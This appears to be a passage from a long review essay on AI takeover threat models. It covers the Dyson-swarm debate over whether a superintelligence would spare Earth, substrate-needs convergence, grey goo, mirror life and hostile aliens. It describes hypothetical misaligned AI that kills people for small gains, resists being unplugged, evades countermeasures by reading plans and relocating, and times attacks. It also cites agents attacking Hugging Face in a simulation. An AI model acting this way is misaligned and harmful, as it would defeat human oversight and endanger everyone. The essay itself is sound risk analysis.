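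This calculation applies to energy from fusion, fission or fossil fuels, and to power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so they add much less heat. But generating 1,210 terawatts at the yield of the one-hectare field would take about 106 million square kilometres of panels, around 70 per cent of all land, so people would run out of farmland before heat became their main problem.

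Machines that collected and used their energy in space, as Bardi expects, would avoid both problems. The heat might not give them much reason to move, though. A chip running at 80 °C can still lose heat to air at 50 °C, in which people could not live for long. Two degrees of warming would slightly raise a data centre's cooling costs, but it would bring people worse heatwaves and poorer harvests. If machines moved to space only when that became cheaper, they might move too late to help anyone.

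### Landry and Ellen's argument from evolution

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen go much further, arguing that self-sufficient machines would eventually make Earth uninhabitable whatever goals they started with, even the goal of protecting people. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen calls this substrate-needs convergence, a substrate being the material something is made of. Unlike instrumental convergence, which comes from an agent's planning, it is supposed to come from natural selection among the machines' parts.

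The argument starts from the fact that parts wear out, so a machine population that lasts has to keep making new ones, and its software and hardware change over time. Some changes happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts survive or multiply, and those parts become more common. Over many generations, the machines reshape their surroundings to suit hardware, which can withstand temperatures and chemicals that would kill people and needs them to be manufactured. Remmelt Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen's post gives reasons the process might be fast, such as that factories can build hardware in days or months while people take decades to grow up, but it doesn't include a calculation.

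Suppose two kinds of self-copying factory start in equal numbers. One uses some of its output to keep the air clean and grows by 18 per cent a year. The other lets its fumes escape and grows by 20 per cent. Even if no factory has the goal of polluting the air, there are about five dirty factories for every clean one after a century, and about 4,500 after 500 years.

Inspectors could reverse the trend by finding and closing just 2 per cent of the dirty factories each year. The dirty ones would then grow by only 17.6 per cent, and their share would slowly fall. Remmelt Ellen replies that inspection then favours whichever harmful variants the inspectors can't detect. The dispute is therefore about how well machines could monitor and correct themselves.

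A reader of the post argues that software could be made almost immune to such changes if copies repeatedly checked one another and switched off any that had become corrupted. These checks would catch almost all random errors. If each copy carries a 256-bit checksum, a number calculated from its entire contents, the chance that a random change leaves the checksum the same is about one in 10⁷⁷. Remmelt Ellen accepts that this works for single bits but says it does not work for complicated problems, such as the combined effects of many factories on their surroundings. That is a fair reply, since no comparable check exists for the atmosphere. But it shows only that control would be difficult, and the argument depends on control being impossible.

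*Substrate Needs Convergence* (Will Petillo, 2024) presents the theory that it is impossible, even in principle, to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life. In the discussion of his summary, *What if alignment is not enough*, several participants agree that the argument depends entirely on the premise that keeping such a system to its goals takes more control than any system could have. The summary leaves the proof of this premise to other work, and a reader who asks for a link is told that the argument takes a lot of time and patience to understand. The premise is a conjecture until someone sets out a proof that others can check.

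Another participant objects that small errors need not build up, because people run very complicated systems with few failures and can add backups. In response, a defender of the theory cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though the company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it. The accident is evidence that controls sometimes fail, but not that failures accumulate until the whole system is lost.

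Another, more persuasive reply is that people often notice when a technology has gone wrong because it harms them, and this pushes them to plan more carefully. If machines made the air unbreathable, they would keep working while people died, so their own breakdowns would not warn them of the problem. To protect people, they would have to monitor the air and be willing to shut down profitable factories if it became unsafe.

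The same reader also suggests that a well-meaning AI could keep most of its industry on uninhabited planets. Remmelt Ellen objects that this assumes the AI would stay well-meaning, which is the point in dispute. Distance would still help, because fumes from a factory on Mars can't reach anyone on Earth. But it would protect people only as long as something kept machines from building factories on Earth. Even if most machines left, a single group that stayed and kept multiplying could cause the same harm.

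## The price of leaving Earth its sunlight

Machines that moved into space could still harm people by capturing sunlight before it reached Earth. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors around the Sun that together capture most of its light. If a superintelligence built one and left no gap for Earth, plants would stop growing. Leaving a gap would sacrifice almost none of the swarm's energy, but several writers doubt that a superintelligence would leave one even so.

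### Seventy-seven dollars

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance d, its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Earth's share, with distances in metres, is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

In 2024 Yudkowsky used this number to argue against people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, he multiplies the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, by Earth's share of the Sun's light and gets $77.18. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but he doesn't give that amount to everyone who would like it.

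Yudkowsky means the comparison narrowly. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted it, so his wealth explains little about what he buys. Yudkowsky adds that if a superintelligence did want people to live, it wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and the same fraction of Arnault's wealth is less than a twentieth of a cent.

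### A gap that has to move

Earth travels around the Sun, so a gap in one place would line up with it only briefly each year. If the collectors were fixed, the builders would have to leave a whole ring open. Seen from the Sun, Earth is 2R/d radians wide. On a sphere of radius r, a ring of that width takes up

(2πr × r × 2R/d) / 4πr² = R/d ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

of the surface. This is about 94,000 times Earth's share of the light, and would cost Arnault about $7 million.

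Both figures depend on treating the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so the light heading for Earth fills a disc about 860,000 kilometres across as it passes Mercury's orbit. A gap of that size would take up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of a sphere at Mercury's distance, and a permanent ring-shaped gap of that width would take up 0.7 per cent. Most of the light that came through would miss Earth, but a second layer of collectors further out could catch nearly all of that stray light. Without the second layer, the price would be well above $77, though still small.

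Every orbit around the Sun passes through the plane of Earth's orbit, so orbiting collectors can't leave a ring open there for Earth's sunlight. They can instead turn edge-on whenever they cross the path of sunlight to Earth. A collector circling the Sun at Mercury's distance, in the same plane as Earth, would pass between the Sun and Earth every 116 days and have to stay edge-on for at most six and a half hours each time. Only the collectors in the path at a given moment would lose any light.

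The extra steering would add little to what a swarm already needs. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) notes that only a limited number of collector belts can fit around a star without crossing. However, the system would have to keep the path of Earth's sunlight clear for as long as people needed the light, which includes removing any broken collectors that drifted into it.

### Taking Mercury apart

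In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how fast a civilisation could build a swarm. They wanted to show how easily intelligent life could spread between galaxies, which makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. In their design, machines take Mercury apart and turn half of its mass into collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Spread over a whole sphere at that distance, this material would weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, about as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

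The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into throwing material off the planet, and that the machines need five years to turn the material into working collectors. On these figures, the first square kilometre powers the launch of about 33 kilograms a second. Five years of launches provide enough material for about 670 more square kilometres, which then power the next round.

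Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years. Because the collectors take five years to make, Earth's sunlight would hardly change for the first 30 years and then disappear within about five.

The 31 years begin once a fully automated mine is running on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task people can, and concede that predicting when such machines will exist is much harder than showing that physics allows them. If robots wore out as fast as Lee fears, much of the energy and material would go into repairs.

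*On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that advanced AI will take the Sun itself apart within 10,000 years, because computers need matter and the Sun contains nearly all the matter nearby. A gap in the swarm would then be useless, and people would survive only if the AI system gave them artificial light.

### Small gains and possible rivals

Before Yudkowsky made his comparison, his colleague Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would kill them even for a small gain. Like the agent that mined both the asteroid and the island, it could use both the Sun and the living things on Earth. Soares recalls, though he hadn't checked the figure in years, that burning the living matter on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. The AI could use this energy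 to launch its probes slightly sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

Soares also expects Earth to freeze once the system encloses the Sun. Whether it would freeze depends on what the system does with the energy. If the system used all the energy inside the swarm, it would have to radiate the same amount as heat. If it radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does today, but as infrared. Plants can't grow on infrared, so crops would fail even if the oceans stayed liquid.

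His other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if people themselves did not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have estimated how much the system would gain. He guesses between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, he argues, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many causes, including the environment and respect for gods whose existence they doubt. On the same scale, Earth's sunlight would cost about $45,000 a year.

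Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of argument is that random generosity would almost certainly miss any particular cause. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things to buy. But Christiano doesn't think a system would choose its causes at random. People would have created it and dealt with it, and he sees many ways it could come to care a little about them.

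Christiano also thinks that a powerful system could guard against a rival using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and that this would reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion. Another participant in the discussion added that providing several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. Such precautions would be harder for a system that had only just taken over, so Soares's point about rivals is strongest early on.

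### What a month costs

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by something closer to a month than a year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, provides the figures needed to work out what this would cost. Nothing that leaves Earth now can ever get further than galaxies that are currently 16.5 billion light years away, because space is expanding. This limit shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable region loses about 3/16,500,000,000 of its volume annually, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. A month's delay costs a twelfth of that:

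1/12 × 1/5,000,000,000 = 1/60,000,000,000.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion |
| One million years | 1 in 5,000 |

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a month's delay would put less than one galaxy out of reach on average. This is within Christiano's range. The figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

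Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a swarm could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy in about six hours. Giving up Earth's share of the sunlight would add about ten microseconds. Building slowly enough to keep waste heat and pollution from making Earth uninhabitable would cause a much longer delay, of a month. Christiano thinks that damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is a much more plausible threat than the swarm.

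In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) concludes that human civilisation has no need to hurry. Whole galaxies become unreachable every year, but he argues that the relative loss is what matters, and that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

An AI system could reason the same way. Delaying by a month to protect people would be worthwhile if it raised the system's chance of success by more than one in 60 billion. Christiano suggests that people could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won a conflict, and offer them resources if they behave kindly. A system that suspected it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people. Soares accepts that a system might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he considers this very different from what most people hope for when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them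 alone.

The same arithmetic can also give the system a reason to kill people. If survivors had more than a one-in-60-billion chance of building a rival that took everything, the system would expect to lose more from that risk than from the delay. Christiano's estimate of "much less" than one in a billion does not show whether the risk would be below that threshold. Because the system would lose so little by leaving Earth its sunlight, the decision would depend almost entirely on other considerations.

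### When a little concern is not enough

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that protecting people would probably take well under a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Greenblatt also describes cases in which an AI's slight concern for people would not be enough to protect them.

One is impatience. The calculation above values galaxies reached in the distant future as highly as resources available today. If a system valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4 per cent of the total from a month's delay, roughly 250 million times as much as before. Greenblatt points out that an impatient system would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with people.

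Competition could make an AI lose even more by leaving Earth its sunlight. Suppose two AI systems of equal size are each doubling their industry every month, and one stops for a month to protect Earth. Its rival doubles in that time, so the system that stopped falls from a half to a third of their combined industry. If both had stopped, each would still have half, and together they would have lost only one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies. Both would prefer this, but each would need to trust the other to stop.

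For this reason, Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. He also worries about weaker systems that kill many people while taking over, for example by carrying out threats. He considers complete indifference a possible cause, but a less likely one than conflict, killing during the takeover, or a specific preference incompatible with human survival. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive lead.

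An AI system with only slight concern for people might also keep them alive only in a way that uses few resources, possibly without sunlight. Greenblatt suggests that a system could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Running them as software might take a trillionth of the system's resources, while preserving Earth might take a billionth.

### How many people would die

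All the estimates in this dispute are conditional on misaligned AI systems having taken over. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die on average, and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. In the discussion of Soares's post, he had first put the chance that more than 99 per cent of people would die at 50 per cent, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent. That large a revision supports his description of his numbers as rough.

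Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if powerful systems had no reason to keep people alive, industrial expansion would kill everyone. But he thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight reason, and an 80 per cent chance that a slight reason would be enough. Multiplying these gives 68 per cent. After allowing for stronger concern, and for systems that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. Other deaths would come from the takeover itself and from systems that actively want to kill people.

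A reader of the notes finds this reasoning sensible but puts the chance of slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If we use 12.5 per cent instead of Greenblatt's 85, slight concern protects people in only 10 per cent of cases, and expansion would kill most people in nearly all the others. The reader and Greenblatt can agree on the resources needed to protect people and still reach almost opposite conclusions.

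Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and answer objections to it online. They explain there that the title does not express complete certainty, though they consider it overwhelmingly likely that AI would kill everyone. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they compare people to an anthill. Most people don't give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it well fed. Similarly, they argue, a superintelligence would spend 800 gigawatts on people only if it preferred this to every other use of the power.

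That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because 800 gigawatts would add almost nothing to what such a system already had. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to everything it could do with the reachable galaxies, and one billionth to human survival. It would lose one 60-billionth by waiting a month, so it would accept the delay, since it values human survival 60 times as much. If it placed no value on human survival and had nothing to gain from it, it would not wait even a day.

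### Whether training leaves any concern

The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether a system misaligned enough to take over would still care slightly about people. Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. Christiano doesn't know of any plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that a system wouldn't care at all.

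Both sides assume that training produces messy goals. Yudkowsky imagines a system whose goals have a hundred uncontrolled parts, and argues that at least one part would probably be open-ended enough to give the system a use for all the Sun's energy. But having that many parts also makes it more likely that at least one concerns people.

That part would have to concern the people who exist. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as human survival. He compares the AI to people who preserve a wilderness but alter it to suit their own tastes or to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

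In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. They have a stake in the answer, since they work at the AI company Mechanize and are defending it against critics who say its work will destroy the world. Their complaint is fair on the question of slight concern, but Greenblatt's 85 per cent is also a guess.

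The evidence from language models is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy in the simulation with no food, but few agents held back from attacking Hugging Face.

Researchers could measure slight concern more directly by letting an agent give up part of its task score to protect a bystander, then reducing the loss from a tenth of the score to a millionth. An agent that cared a little should begin to protect the bystander once the loss was small enough, while an indifferent one would never give up any of its score. The researchers would have to disguise the test, since a model might protect the bystander only because it recognised a moral puzzle.

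Such a test couldn't show whether the concern would last once a system was capable enough to rethink its goals. Bostrom's argument gives Christiano some support here, because if agents protect their final goals, a system that cared slightly about people for their own sake would have a reason to keep caring.

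## Grey goo and mirror life

A self-copying machine or microbe could crowd out living things without having any goal. Scientists have studied two hypothetical cases in some detail. Grey goo is a swarm of microscopic machines that turn living matter into more machines, and mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the ordinary ones. Comparing these cases with AI separates the dangers of planning from those of copying alone.

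### Drexler's replicators

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described grey goo in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He wrote that artificial bacteria able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a laboratory accident might be enough to start this. Though the machines need not be grey or gooey, he used the name to stress that a replicator could out-reproduce every living thing and still be worth less than crabgrass.

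Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out how fast this could happen. He estimates that the smallest machine able to live on biomass would have about 70 million atoms and take around 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed the machines down, their total mass would grow from M₀ to M in the time

t = τ ln(M / M₀),

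where τ is the time each machine takes to make a copy. The first machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Freitas assumes that the machines consist mainly of diamond-like carbon, so the carbon in living things limits their final mass to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. The logarithm is then about 76, and the machines would consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Machines drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to spread around the world. But an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes.

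Energy and chemistry impose other limits. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon, compared with 0.03 per cent for the Earth's crust, and it can also serve as fuel, while rock holds very little usable energy. But biomass is short of some elements the machines would need. Designs from the 1990s contained 19 to 41 times as much sulphur by weight as the human body, and collecting enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower.

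### The heat of a meal

Waste heat is the tightest limit on how fast the machines can replicate. Freitas expects foreseeable manufacturing methods to release about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. If the machines work too fast, the heat cooks the material they consume. The last doubling matters most because it produces half of all the machines.

| Warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
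|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | about 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92 °C, when water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |

No known design is efficient enough for the last column. Freitas therefore concludes that machines slow enough to add only about 4 °C would need roughly 20 months, leaving time to detect and destroy them.

His figure is probably too long. It corresponds to about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat, but he estimates that all living matter contains only about 10²³ joules of chemical energy, so machines that ran on biomass alone would use up their fuel in about four months at the same temperature. However, his calculation leaves out greenhouse gases, which would add to the warming and force the machines to work more slowly to stay below 4 °C. The minimum time is still months, far longer than the two hours it would be if copying speed were the only limit.

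Machines that didn't eat living things could give much less warning. Freitas also considers "grey dust", which floats in the air, takes carbon from carbon dioxide and runs on sunlight. In his example, it dims the Sun by 1 per cent after 1.85 days and blocks it completely after 2, leaving three and a half hours between the first sign and darkness. His proposed defence, a fleet of tiny robots that sweep the air with nets, needs 24 hours for one pass. The dust would stop growing exponentially once its particles shaded one another, but by then plants would be in the dark too. More sensitive dust monitors might detect it earlier.

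Freitas recommends using satellites to watch for unexplained heat, researching defences, and imposing a moratorium on building non-biological replicators that can forage for themselves. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply, objects that his battle strategies are too simple for a real arms race. It also argues that nanotechnology would produce better fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons first, so solving the grey goo problem would not make the technology safe.

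### Factories that don't forage

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Drexler's summary of the paper, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), is that systems that don't copy themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things molecule by molecule. A machine that lives in a forest has to find food, digest many kinds of it and carry all its own instructions, whereas suppliers and an outside computer can do those jobs for a factory machine.

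This removes the main commercial reason to build grey goo. It doesn't rule out someone building it maliciously, and the press release for the paper, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), quotes Drexler saying that runaway replicators are theoretically possible. Freitas had already judged that machines able to consume the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to develop and were very unlikely to arise by accident.

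A ban might not help if attackers are the main worry. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, argues that attempts to block molecular nanotechnology would fail and mostly slow down the responsible groups that develop defences. That argument depends on a working defence being possible, which is much less clear for mirror life.

### Left hands and right hands

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. The molecules that recognise or digest others depend on shape, so one that fits the left-handed form of a molecule may not fit the right-handed form. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, people can taste left-handed glucose but can't get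 energy from it.

A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution can't produce one from ordinary life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* how a laboratory might make one. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and mirror DNA thousands of units long, and other researchers are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Combining these methods could produce a living mirror cell.

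Some of the 38 scientists who published this warning in Science had hoped to build mirror organisms. The group estimated that the ability to do so was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars.

Most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness to feed a mirror bacterium. However, some nutrients, such as glycerol, are achiral, meaning identical to their mirror images. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can grow well on achiral nutrients alone, so its mirror version could as well. Adamala and colleagues find that many natural environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients for common bacteria to grow. Engineers could also enable a mirror bacterium to digest ordinary glucose.

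Mirror bacteria might spread even if they grew slowly, provided little killed them. Viruses that infect bacteria could not infect them, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide fast enough to grow by 100 per cent a day, but predators and viruses kill them at the same rate, so their numbers stay level. If scarce food limited mirror bacteria to 30 per cent growth a day, but they lost only 10 per cent a day, their population would still double in about four days.

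Immune systems also rely on shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that it would fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed the host. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

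The 299-page technical report published with the article warns that losing important species could disrupt whole ecosystems. It considers releasing mirror viruses to attack the mirror bacteria. In a passage Hanks quotes in The Debrief, it concludes that the viruses might reduce the bacteria's numbers but would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm.

### Doubts and policy

No complete mirror bacterium exists to test. IFLScience reports that Michael Kay, one of the 38 scientists, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news, says British scientific advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might also stop the bacteria from infecting cells in the usual ways. Adamala and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that a bacterium that multiplies in blood or tissue need not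 enter cells or attach to them. But it is uncertain whether a mirror bacterium would find enough food there, with the immune system badly weakened against it.

David Relman, another of the scientists, said the group spent several years looking for a fatal flaw in its reasoning and found none, according to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. This is modest evidence, but it is stronger because some members had wanted to create mirror life and so had a reason to find a flaw.

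Adamala and colleagues recommend a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria, including versions designed to depend on a laboratory chemical. Evolution or human error could defeat such a safeguard, and someone else could remove it. They would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and consider monitoring purchases of the ingredients. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, since drugs based on these may last longer in the body.

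*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) aims to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. It reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. An earlier article in The Biologist, *Danger in the mirror*, reported that the scientists behind the warning didn't believe anyone was still actively pursuing mirror bacteria. Both may be true, since some of those scientists had abandoned the goal themselves.

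Kz24.news reports that a scientific board advising the UN secretary-general also warned in 2026 of a possible catastrophe, and that specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss regulation. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists might now be able to detect mirror life. Detection would help enforce a ban or contain an early leak, but it would not remove bacteria from whole ecosystems.

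### Five comparisons with AI

| Question | Grey goo | Mirror bacteria | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does competition require intelligence? | No, though designing the machines would | No, though creating the first cell would | Yes, if the system must outwit people; no, if owners or natural selection drive its growth |
| What does it depend on? | Carbon, energy and scarcer elements | Water, usable nutrients and tolerable temperatures | Electricity, chips and, for now, human labour |
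| What stops its growth? | Heat, lack of material or human defences | Lack of food, or any predators and immune defences that still work | Human opposition, physical limits or a lack of further benefit |
| How does it adapt to countermeasures? | Only as its design allows | By evolution | By planning |
| Could it outlast the biosphere? | Only if it can run on something else, such as sunlight | Only if some strains can make their own food | Only if it no longer needs people |

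Evolution can overcome a threat without foresight because a large population may already contain resistant individuals. If one mirror bacterium in 100 million resists a certain drug, a population of a trillion contains about 10,000 resistant cells. Adding a second drug would probably kill the whole population if resistance to it required a separate, equally rare mutation, because only one cell in 10¹⁶ would resist both.

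Using two drugs against mirror bacteria might work in a hospital, but not across the planet. Freitas cites an estimate of 5 × 10³⁰ ordinary bacteria on Earth. If mirror bacteria reached a billionth of that number, about 500,000 of them would resist both drugs before anyone used either. An AI system could survive a countermeasure with fewer copies, because it could read about the plan and move its work elsewhere before people acted.

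Grey goo can be similarly deceptive only if someone designs it to be. In Freitas's malicious scenario, someone programs machines to multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and all start destroying living things at once. A misaligned AI system could choose when to attack without a person programming the timing.

Whether a replicator could outlast the biosphere depends more on what it consumes than on how intelligent it is. Machines that could digest only biomass would run out of fuel, but Freitas also describes "grey lichen" that could cover rocks and live on sunlight. A mirror version of *E. coli* would probably decline if the organisms that supplied its nutrients died out, but a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could get its carbon from carbon dioxide, which is achiral. AI systems don't consume living things, but they currently depend on human workers, who need food from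 the biosphere.

### Planning and copying

Some of the arguments about AI do not depend on machines having goals. A population that copies itself will use more resources until something stops it. Bardi's multiplying solar panels and Landry and Ellen's evolving factories are examples of such populations. Thorstad's objection that agents value other things besides power does not apply to them, because a self-copier such as a bacterium has no other values that could restrain it.

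These arguments do require something that can reproduce. Until AI is self-sufficient, machines multiply only because people keep building them.

Instrumental convergence is needed to predict other behaviour, such as Omohundro's chess robot resisting being unplugged even if it never copied itself. Such predictions assume that the robot plans and that nothing else it values holds it back. Grey goo and mirror bacteria are not evidence for either assumption. Freitas can estimate the speed of grey goo from its food and waste heat, whereas the chess robot's behaviour depends on what training taught it to value.

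The two kinds of danger could combine if an AI system designed replicators, as in Cotra's suggestion of tiny, partly biological machines. The replicators would not need goals of their own, because the system could decide when and where to release them.

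## Alien contact, nuclear war and climate change

A civilisation that spread from star to star would also make plans and copy itself. Writers have imagined aliens invading Earth since at least H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), and they disagree about the prospect for many of the same reasons people disagree about AI. Nuclear war and climate change could also kill billions of people, but soot and heatwaves have no goals that resources could serve. Comparing these threats with AI helps to separate the damage any disaster could do from the damage that only an opponent with its own plans could do.

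### Whether aliens would want Earth

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts possible encounters by whether they would help people, harm them or make little difference, without estimating how likely each one is. Because people have had radio for only about a century, Baum and his colleagues expect any civilisation that can reach Earth to be far more advanced, and they expect the outcome to depend mainly on what that civilisation wants.

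A selfish alien civilisation, which values only its own interests, might try to eat or enslave people. Baum and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Earth's organic molecules may have the wrong handedness to feed them. A society able to cross interstellar space should also have solved its food and labour problems already, using machines, artificial synthesis and conservation.

Carrying resources home would also make little sense. In the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, independent researcher Ivliev (2026) calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, sending metal home at that speed would cost more than $60,000 a kilogram, not counting the cost of slowing it down on arrival.

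Aliens that reached Earth could use its resources. Earth receives 12.5 gigawatt-hours of sunlight in about a quarter of a millisecond, so a machine that settled here and built copies of itself could soon recover the energy its journey took. The argument that aliens wouldn't need Earth therefore doesn't show that Earth would be useless to them, and the argument that AI would leave people alone because space suits it better has the same gap. The AI case is more worrying in one respect, because aliens would have to travel light years to reach Earth's resources, while an AI system would start on Earth.

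Baum and colleagues call their second reason for optimism the Sustainability Solution. Exponential growth may be impossible to sustain across a galaxy, so civilisations that attempt it would collapse. Those that last would have learned to manage their resources and would have less reason to take anyone else's. The exception is a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which grows as fast as it can without collapsing. They think it would probably consume all of Earth's resources and destroy humanity if people got in its way.

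Expansionist civilisations may matter more than their rarity suggests, because one that settled every system within reach would arrive at far more planets than peaceful civilisations, which might send a few explorers out of curiosity. Most of the civilisations that reached a given planet might therefore be dangerous, even if most civilisations were harmless.

Even a benevolent alien civilisation might still harm humanity. Baum and colleagues call a civilisation universalist if it gives equal weight to the same things wherever they occur. If such a civilisation valued lives, it might conclude that Earth's resources could support more of them if humans were gone. It might also attack humanity to protect other civilisations from a species that was growing too fast. Baum and colleagues therefore recommend that humanity avoid looking as if it is expanding, and they note that aliens could detect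 greenhouse gases in Earth's atmosphere from a distance.

An indifferent alien civilisation could destroy humanity without noticing, as people have wiped out species they didn't know existed. Benevolent aliens might also lose control of an AI system or of self-copying probes, which would pose the same danger to humanity as a human-built AI.

### Garrett's explanation for the silent sky

Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the tension between this lack of evidence and the apparently large number of places where intelligent life could arise. One proposed answer is a "great filter", a step that almost nothing gets past on the way from lifeless matter to a civilisation spread across the stars.

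Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?*, proposes that AI is the filter. He expects AI to advance much faster than space travel, because building settlements on other planets takes energy, materials and solutions to medical and political problems. A civilisation would therefore develop superintelligence while it still lived on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release a deadly virus because it judged that people used too much energy and space.

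To estimate how many civilisations would be detectable, he uses the Drake equation:

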